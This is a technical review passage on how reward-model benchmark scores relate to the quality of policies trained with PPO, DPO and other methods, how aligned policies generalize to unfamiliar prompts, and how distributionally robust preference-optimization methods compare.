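Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72. It falls to −0.72 without the three bad reward models, which were trained on reversed preference labels. For the other 14, the RewardBench 2 score still has a correlation of 0.66 with the result of best-of-16 selection.

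The reversal has two causes. The nine matched reward models differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO differed by at most 1.2 points, so any decent reward model did about equally well. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers, but they worked poorly for training, and one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

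Some of the runs differ in only one respect. Two Tulu-based reward models trained on the same data with the same settings produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. A Llama-based one trained the same way produced a policy that scored 56.4, so the mismatch in base model lowered the score by 3 to 4 points. Keeping the Tulu base but switching to Skywork's preference data gave 58.5, a drop of 1 to 2 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this second drop to unfamiliar prompts, but Skywork's data also has different answers and labels and is less than a third the size.

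They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Why ranking answers well is not enough

Tulu generated the answers in both experiments, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently rank its ordinary answers. The problem must come either from answers that the policy generates later in training or from something other than the ranking. Best-of-16 selection only picks from answers that the policy already generates, so it can't cause the kind of overoptimization seen in reinforcement learning.

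The size of the gaps between scores matters too. A reward model that scores the best of 16 answers only 0.001 above the rest selects perfectly, but such a small gap gives reinforcement learning almost no signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that the variance of the rewards across a policy's own answers correlated strongly with how much the reward rose in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. Low variance may be part of the problem with the Llama-based reward models. However, the performance gap remained when Malik and colleagues reduced the KL penalty by about a third, which should have helped if the rewards were too weak to overcome the penalty.

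They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model, much as LLM judges do. Training with a Llama-based reward model might therefore make a Tulu policy's answers more like Llama's, though the bias looks too small to explain a 4-point loss.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some of these errors do no harm. In the simplest version of their theory, training changes the log-odds score behind each answer's probability at a rate of

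$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes therefore has almost no effect.

An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and a useless one 60%, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.205. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008 for the excellent answer and 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115 for the mediocre one, so the policy first shifts toward the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01 and training reinforces only the excellent answer. The faulty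 model can therefore train the policy better, even though it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

Shang and colleagues prove their results for a single prompt and a simplified policy. They also used Llama, OLMo and Qwen models to test versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These versions usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Calculating them also requires knowing the starting policy, so a public leaderboard can't provide them for every user.

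*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score. The policy trained with its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its rewards largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy on three benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' performance. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947. The verdict accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would keep their correlation low in any case.

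### Policies judged by voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people's votes to judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 leading models. It also includes 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, from tests of math, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. For each of these prompts, a single model wrote 32 answers, so a reward model can't identify the correct one from a stronger model's style.

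They then chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and they used each reward model's scores to build a separate set of preference pairs. The preferred answer was the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models. DPO training on these sets produced nine policies, one per reward model. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to the Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on these policies and three unaltered Llama models.

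| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
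| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy would win 56% of decisive votes against the worst. Four of the nine reward models, including by far the largest, did not improve the policy.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with this ranking. But with only nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and including only high scorers narrowed the range of scores. It is safer to conclude that RewardBench scores no longer separated the top reward models than that developers should prefer the lower scorers.

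PPE did better. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and Frick and colleagues give an overall correlation of 0.77. The 95% interval around that figure runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it is probably too high because they compared many measures on the same nine policies. Most of the training prompts also came from the same pool of Arena conversations as PPE's votes, so the experiment involved little prompt shift. (Frick and several of the others had worked on the Athene models, which came first and second, but blind voting protects the ranking itself.)

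A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did. This may be because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is poor, and an average hides such areas.

PPE's correlation is compatible with the PPO results. In PPE's experiment, the reward models scored only answers from the starting policy, and DPO then trained on a fixed set of pairs. This is much closer to best-of-16 selection than to PPO, where the answers keep changing during training. Frick and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other algorithms or base models.

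### What a high benchmark score can depend on

In many older test pairs, the better answer came from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could often pick the better answer by recognizing the strong model's style. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) usually had GPT-4o write both answers and introduced small errors into one. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

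On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favors the worse answer, even a leading Skywork model scored 46.6%, worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the quality of policies after PPO. This correlation did not hold when the base models differed. In the 17-model experiment, the three Llama-based reward models also had the highest RM-Bench scores.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, kept RewardBench's pairs and changed their wording or format in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better. They tested ten leading reward models. These are two models' accuracies before and after some of the changes, in percent:

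| Change | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 |
| One wrong letter in 30% of words | 91 → 85 | 88 → 78 |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 |
| Math answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 |
| Wrong code added after the right code, where it never runs | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 |
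| Comments calling right code bad and wrong code good | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 |

The last two changes are designed to mislead and might also fool a hurried human reader. Ordinary policies also don't write in look-alike letters, so the paraphrases and swapped formats are more relevant to training. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its result in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. The Skywork model lost 22 points when the two formats were swapped, so it had relied partly on the box, while InternLM2 had not.

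Paraphrasing can blur a real difference between two answers, so not all of that loss comes from the reward model. But the changes also affected how the models ranked. Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate one lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training answer $y$ to get $\tilde y$ and penalized any difference between the two scores:

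$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ is 10. The results were, in percent:

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, ordinary → penalized | Changed pairs, ordinary → penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat, hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

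The drop in accuracy caused by the changes shrank by about half in both chat categories, from 16.6 to 8.7 points in the hard one. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the penalized model was less accurate on both the original and the changed pairs. The real gain is 3 to 4 points on changed pairs in the other three categories. Still, training on paraphrases alone also helped with typing errors and misleading comments, which is impressive.

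The penalized reward model also chose better answers than the ordinary one when each picked from 64 candidates. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, its choices won up to 59% of comparisons, and 52% to 58% when the two answers were almost equally long. The samples of similar-length answers had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the lower of those percentages could be due to chance.

### Looking for disagreements

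Any fixed benchmark gives developers something to tune to. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead search for new test cases on which two reward models disagree. Their method, PMDC, starts with prompts from six existing benchmarks, which a language model rewrites into harder variants. Models drawn from a pool of 20 answer 1,000 of these prompts, five answers to each. After rescaling every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, PMDC looks for the pairs of answers with the largest

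$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two reward models' scores. If A puts the first answer ahead by 0.6 and B puts the second ahead by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. Ten reward models form 45 pairings, and the top ten cases from each make 450. Claude Sonnet 4 acts as the *oracle*, deciding which answer is better, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into a ranking.

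The ranking differed a lot from RewardBench 2's. Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter model (V2, built on Llama 3.1) had the highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues list, 84.1%, but came last here. It agreed with the oracle on 24.9% of its cases, compared with 36.7% for an old DeBERTa model and 91.6% for Skywork's older Gemma 2 27B model, which came first.

When two reward models disagree, one must be right and the other wrong, so these percentages have to average close to 50% however good the models are. A score of 24.9% means that the model was usually wrong in its most extreme disagreements with other models, not that it misjudges three answers in four overall.

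The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If one outlying score squeezes the rest of a model's scores together, that model's preferences all look weak. PMDC will then mostly select cases where the other model is very confident, and a model is more likely to be right when it is confident.

Claude, the LLM oracle, agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a 200-case subset, and with two other LLM judges at least 95% of the time. That is well above the usual agreement on chat answers, presumably because extreme disagreements tend to involve answers of clearly different quality. This agreement only partly eases the concern about relying on an LLM oracle, because the oracle and the researchers may both prefer fuller answers. In a published example about lemmings, both answers debunk the myth of mass suicide, and the oracle preferred the one that Luo and colleagues label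 comprehensive. They count the reward model's choice of the shorter answer as length bias. If the oracle does prefer fuller answers, it would lower the scores of recent reward models that no longer share that preference. Checking how often the oracle chose the longer answer would help show whether it has this preference.

The ranking hardly changed over five runs with new prompts and answers, but a consistent bias would also produce a stable ranking. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of the disputed pairs, which raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%. They did not train a policy with any of the ten reward models, but the PPE experiment had used three of them to train policies. Of those three policies, the one trained with the reward model PMDC ranked first had the lowest Arena score, 5 points below that of the model it started from.

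## Aligned policies on unfamiliar prompts

Once training ends, a policy answers users without the reward model, so its behavior on unfamiliar prompts needs separate tests. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early one when they introduced DPO. They trained two policies from the same 6-billion-parameter model on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries, one with DPO and one with PPO. Both policies then summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one supplied in the dataset, and the win rates were:

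| Policy | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% |

DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10. This is a little surprising, because PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, and because DPO's implicit reward transfers worse than an explicit reward model at ranking other models' answers. Evidently, a model can write better answers even if its implicit reward is worse at ranking them.

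The drops of 25 and 31 points may be partly due to a change in the summaries the policies competed against. Reddit users wrote those in the first column and journalists wrote those in the second, so even a policy that summarized both kinds of text equally well might win less often on news. The news test also left out the model from before preference training, so it can't show whether learning from Reddit comparisons helped with news articles at all.

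### Supervised training, best-of-16 and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: supervised fine-tuning alone, best-of-16 selection from the supervised model's answers, and RLHF with PPO. They trained the summarizing policies themselves and took the instruction-following ones from *AlpacaFarm*. In their own training runs, they chose settings using only familiar data, as developers must when they don't know what users will ask.

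| Task | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
| Instructions | New prompts generated in the same way as the training prompts | AlpacaEval's prompts |
| Instructions | The same | Sequential Instructions, which ask for several steps that often build on each other |

GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers. People had written the reference summaries, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated the reference answers to the instructions. The *generalization gap* is the win rate on familiar prompts minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones.

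Best-of-16 produced the best summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by RLHF and then supervised training. All three did worse on news, by about the same amount. The reward model agreed with people on 75.8% of the Reddit pairs and 71.6% of the news pairs, but people also agree with each other less on the news pairs, so the reward model may not have become worse. Best-of-16 and the supervised policy dropped by the same amount, as one would expect if the reward model still chose well from a poorer set of summaries.

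In instruction following, RLHF performed best on every test set. The three methods had about equal generalization gaps on AlpacaEval, although RLHF and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 points in direct comparisons with the supervised policy. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF had a much smaller gap than the other two methods. Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalizes better than supervised training, particularly as test prompts differ more from the training data.

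That conclusion depends mostly on Sequential Instructions, which may not be the largest shift from the training prompts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared the average embedding (a numerical representation of meaning) of each test set's prompts with that of the training prompts. The similarity was 0.15 for Sequential Instructions, 0.13 for the familiar test set, 0.08 for AlpacaEval and 0.02 for Reddit posts. Sequential Instructions make harder requests about familiar subjects, so the result supports the claim that RLHF works on harder prompts more than the claim that it works on unfamiliar ones. RLHF had no special advantage on news articles, which are a clear change of subject for a policy trained on Reddit posts.

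The judge is another reason for caution. Kirk and colleagues had two people check GPT-4's verdicts on 25 prompts from each summary test set:

| Win rate against the reference summary | RLHF | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, GPT-4's verdicts | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts, people's verdicts | 48% | 40% |
| News articles, GPT-4's verdicts | 24% | 8% |
| News articles, people's verdicts | 30% | 30% |

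GPT-4's individual verdicts matched people's 69% to 74% of the time, which is normal for summaries. Yet on the news articles, GPT-4's verdicts made RLHF three times as successful as supervised training, while people's verdicts showed no difference. With 25 prompts, each figure could easily be off by 15 points, so the check doesn't overturn the main results. But it shows that a judge whose agreement with people is normal can still differ from them on whether RLHF helped on unfamiliar prompts.

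### The loss of diversity

RLHF also made the summaries more alike. Kirk and colleagues had each policy write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and calculated two kinds of diversity:

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,16}\}\big), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\big(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{500,1}\}\big)$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th summary of post $i$, and $D$ measures how varied a set of texts is. The first kind compares summaries of the same post, and the second compares summaries of different posts. The three versions of $D$ are based on distinct word sequences, differences in meaning measured with embeddings, and how often sentences contradict each other.

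By the first two measures, RLHF produced much less varied summaries of the same post than supervised training did. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, as if the policy used one style for every post. The third measure showed no meaningful difference. Best-of-16 sampling also uses a reward model but did not reduce variety across posts, so using a reward model doesn't by itself cause that loss.

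Some loss of variety is built into the objective. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. Kirk and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, so if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. According to the formula, raising $\beta$ should preserve variety, but when they raised it, the policy performed worse and its answers to a given post became less varied.

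Reduced diversity hardly matters for a summary, since the user needs only one good one. It matters more for fiction and for any method that samples many answers and picks the best. The effect seems to depend on the task. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity in their first tests on instructions, where the answers are longer and the measures may work less well. On familiar instructions, Janiak and colleagues measured an embedding diversity of 0.258 after supervised training, 0.264 after PPO and 0.246 after DPO.

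### Six methods on harmful requests

Janiak and colleagues extended the comparison to DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to supervised training. All the methods started from *AlpacaFarm*'s supervised 7-billion-parameter model and used the same mixture of about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer against a reference answer on separate criteria.

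The safety results show the largest differences between familiar and unfamiliar prompts anywhere in this comparison. The familiar prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the training examples, and the unfamiliar ones come from two other collections, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. These are the percentages of harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
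|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

On familiar prompts, KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. On DataAdvisor's prompts, it gave harmful answers 17 times as often. A developer who checked only held-out prompts from the training source would have had no warning of this, because every method except the supervised baseline scored under 9% there. (The baseline never saw the safety examples, so its high rates say little about supervised training as such.)

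PPO refused at most about 5% of harmless prompts and DPO at most about 3%, so their low rates didn't come from refusing everything. The scores are fairly trustworthy, since people agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts.

Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model, so their results are worth comparing. If the supervised policy's answers to a DataAdvisor prompt were independent and each had a 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful on only 23% of prompts, but best-of-16 gave a harmful answer on 73.9%. Either the supervised policy gave 16 harmful answers to most of these prompts, leaving no safe one to choose, or the reward model scored harmful answers above safe ones. A shortage of safe answers is probably part of the reason, because sampling at a low temperature, which makes the candidates more alike, raised the harmful rate to 88.1%.

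PPO training made refusals more probable on PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts, so it doesn't depend on which answers the supervised policy happens to produce. The policy generalized well to DataAdvisor's prompts, where refusals also became more probable although the reward model never scored its answers there.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalized poorly because its loss includes a supervised training term. That can't be the whole explanation, because KTO has no supervised term in its loss and still did far worse than DPO and PPO on unfamiliar prompts.

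### Factual answers and the trouble with gaps

On harmless prompts, the differences were smaller. These are the percentages of answers that the judge considered at least as factual as the reference:

| Method | Familiar | AlpacaEval | Sequential Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 82.9 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 |
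| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 |

Most methods did better on Sequential Instructions than on familiar prompts, so their gaps are negative. Nobody would conclude that unfamiliar prompts make a policy more accurate. The reference answers were probably easier to match on that set. A single gap mixes what happened to the policy with what happened to its opponent, and only a comparison between two methods' gaps removes the second part:

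$$\text{gap}_A - \text{gap}_B = \big(A_{\text{familiar}} - B_{\text{familiar}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{unfamiliar}} - B_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big)$$

DPO led supervised training by 2.5 points on familiar prompts and by 5.7 on AlpacaEval, so the gap between its scores on the two is 3.2 points smaller. Comparing gaps can still make a weak method look good, because a policy that does equally badly on all prompts has no gap.

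PPO appears to have generalized worst on factuality in Janiak and colleagues' results, although they write that supervised training did. PPO had the largest gap on AlpacaEval (18.8 points, compared with 13.5 for supervised training) and was the only method whose score fell on Sequential Instructions. KTO and DPO did best on both unfamiliar sets, about 7 to 10 points ahead of PPO.

Length may explain much of this. The factuality criterion covers completeness as well as accuracy, and DPO and KTO wrote long answers. On AlpacaEval, the judge found only 26% of DPO's answers and 32% of KTO's at least as concise as the reference, compared with 56% of PPO's. When refusing harmful requests, DPO suggested something constructive most often, but PPO best balanced such suggestions with brevity.

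Some of RLHF's advantage on multi-step requests in the earlier result may have come from writing longer answers. The PPO policy that Kirk and colleagues took from *AlpacaFarm* tends to write long answers, and it did much better than supervised training on Sequential Instructions. The new PPO policy, which had safety examples in its training data, did not become long-winded, and its factuality on the same prompts was no better than the supervised policy's. The two studies used different judges and criteria, so this comparison isn't proof.

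### Real and synthetic training prompts

If policies do worse on unfamiliar prompts, training them on prompts like those users will send should help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). They built one preference dataset from real chatbot users' prompts in the LMSYS dataset and another from synthetic prompts, and kept everything else the same. For both datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, and Nemotron-4-340B, a large reward model, labeled them. Nemotron also scored the trained policies, so training and testing used the same standard for a good answer.

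On other LMSYS prompts, the policy trained on real prompts reached a higher average reward and a higher win rate than the policy trained on synthetic prompts. An LLM judge assigned the MT-Bench scores, which fluctuated too much to show which policy was better. The comparison on LMSYS prompts can't show that real prompts are better in general. They might have helped only because they matched the test prompts, and synthetic training prompts might have done better on a synthetic test.

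A second set of results is more informative. Sun and colleagues trained policies on LMSYS prompts with several methods, then tested them on new LMSYS prompts and on AlpacaEval's, which are only mildly different. The figures are win rates against the supervised starting model, in percent, with Nemotron deciding:

| Method | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
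| DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| RLOO, with Nemotron as the reward | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| RLOO, with a learned reward model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

In this experiment, a mild change of prompts moved the win rate by at most 3.1 points, sometimes upward. Errors in the learned reward had a much larger effect. Replacing Nemotron with a reward model trained on Nemotron's own preferences lowered the win rate by 18 to 26 points, and training on the learned reward also led to overoptimization.

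If preference training and supervised training both worked less well on AlpacaEval's prompts, the trained policy would still beat its starting model about as often, so the win rates would not reveal the failure. Nemotron's scores also don't show which answers people would prefer.

### Training for the worst mix of prompts

Developers often can't collect the prompts that future users will send. *Distributionally robust optimization* tries to prepare for them anyway. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training mix of prompts. Robust training minimizes the loss on the worst mix within a set distance of it:

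$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\omega:\; d(\omega,\alpha)\,\le\,\rho}\; \sum_{g} \omega_g\, L_g(\pi)$$

Here $L_g$ is the policy's loss on prompts of type $g$, $\alpha$ is the training mix, $\omega$ is an alternative mix, and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed between the two mixes. A common distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each prompt type's share.

Suppose that 90% of the training prompts are everyday questions and 10% are legal ones, and that policy A has a loss of 0.4 on the first type and 0.9 on the second. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. If users send equal numbers of both, the loss is 0.65. The distance between those two mixes is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Policy B is worse on everyday questions, with a loss of 0.5, but better on legal ones, with 0.6:

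| Distance allowed | Worst mix | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90:10 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 70:30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 50:50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Ordinary training selects A, and robust training with a distance of 0.2 or more selects B. B does 0.06 worse than A on the familiar mix and 0.10 better on the even one. Whether B is the better choice depends on how likely the even mix is, which the method doesn't estimate.

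Training alternates between two steps. The first multiplies each type's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one and stay within the allowed distance. The second updates the policy on the reweighted prompts. With $\eta = 1$, one reweighting changes policy A's mix from 90:10 to about 85:15.

This reweighting helps little when a type of prompt has a high loss because people disagree about the answers. It also can't prepare the policy for types of prompts that are missing from the training data.

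The choice of distance affects the second weakness. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) sets out the usual options. The even mix in the example is 0.51 away from the training mix under the KL divergence and 1.78 away under the chi-squared divergence. Under both, any mix that includes a prompt type missing from training is infinitely far away, so no finite limit covers it. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another, so a limit on this distance can cover prompts that never appeared in training if they are close to ones that did.

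### What the robust methods protect against

Most robust methods for preference training address changes in something other than the prompts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced WDPO and KLDPO, versions of DPO based on the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence, for cases where a model's users have different preferences from the people who labeled the data. The paper reports that ordinary DPO degrades when the rewards used in training and testing differ, and that both robust versions degrade less.

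*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses response shift instead. Its method, DoRA, is for datasets in which only some of the answers resemble what people want. It estimates how closely each example matches that target and concentrates the worst-case loss on the examples that match best. This avoids spending effort on bad cases that don't matter, a common fault of robust training. However, DoRA needs examples of the target. Where human-approved answers are scarce, the paper suggests using answers from a strong model such as GPT-4, which would also bring in that model's style.

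*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three protections in one DPO-type loss. The first reweights groups of examples as described above. The second looks for the small change to each prompt's embedding that raises the loss the most, then trains on the changed prompt with the same two answers. This assumes that the better answer stays the same, which is reasonable when a word is replaced with a synonym but not for every small change, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer.

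The third allows for wrong labels. If $M$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the ordinary DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$. Suppose that up to a share $\rho_S$ of the labels could be the wrong way round. Flipping a label changes the loss by exactly $M$, so the worst case for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-M}\big) + \rho_S\, M, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } M = \log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$$

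With $\rho_S$ at 0.05, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% probability for the preferred answer. The ordinary loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows.

### What they gained and what they cost

Jian and Yang tested the methods on preference pairs that they built from a dataset of short texts labeled by emotion. They changed the shares of six groups of examples, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the reward function behind the preferences, or did all three at once. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly by policies built on Qwen 2.5 0.5B:

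| Method | Familiar | New group shares | Synonyms | New preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, group part only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, label part only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
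| TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

WDPO showed the expected trade-off, losing 2.0 points on familiar data and gaining 0.9 to 1.9 on the shifted tests. Dr. DPO, an earlier method meant for noisy data, lost accuracy on all five tests. TPO gained 2.3 to 2.8 points on the shifted tests without losing any on familiar data.

The gains were less dependable with a second model, Llama 3.2 1B. WDPO lost 1.2 points on familiar data and gained nothing on any shifted test. Ordinary DPO left little room for improvement, since its accuracy under the shifts was already within 2 points of its 88.8% on familiar data. Jian and Yang report that TPO still had the highest average accuracy on every test.

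The results for TPO's separate parts cast some doubt on the explanation that each part protects against its own kind of shift. If it did, the label part should have done best of the three when the preferences changed, but the prompt part beat it by 1.7 points. When the group shares changed, all three parts did about equally well, and in the group with the lowest accuracy, the prompt part beat the group part, 80.4% to 76.8%. It seems more likely that each part makes training more cautious in general, much as stopping early would. Comparing TPO with DPO trained under a stronger penalty or for a shorter time would help settle this.

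These tests also use only mildly unfamiliar prompts. They change the proportions of prompt types that the policy had already seen, or swap in synonyms that barely change a prompt's meaning. The scores measure how well the policy ranks pairs under artificial reward functions, not how well it writes.

Robust training may also need more data. For a simplified kind of policy, Jian and Yang prove that TPO's error in estimating the best parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the smallest group. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells prove a faster rate, $n^{-1/2}$, for a family of robust methods that includes WDPO. At this rate, halving the error takes four times as much data. Their proof covers changes in preferences, not in prompts.

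To test what the policies write, Jian and Yang trained larger Llama models on the models' own answers, labeled by ArmoRM, and ran six standard tests that don't need a judge. One of them, IFEval, uses a program to check whether an answer follows exact instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% on IFEval with DPO and 77.5% to 79.6% with TPO, depending on $\rho_S$. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% with DPO and 63.5% to 65.6% with TPO. The gains were smaller with the 1-billion-parameter model, and one TPO setting did slightly worse than DPO. On the other five tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning and math, no score changed by more than 1.4 points.
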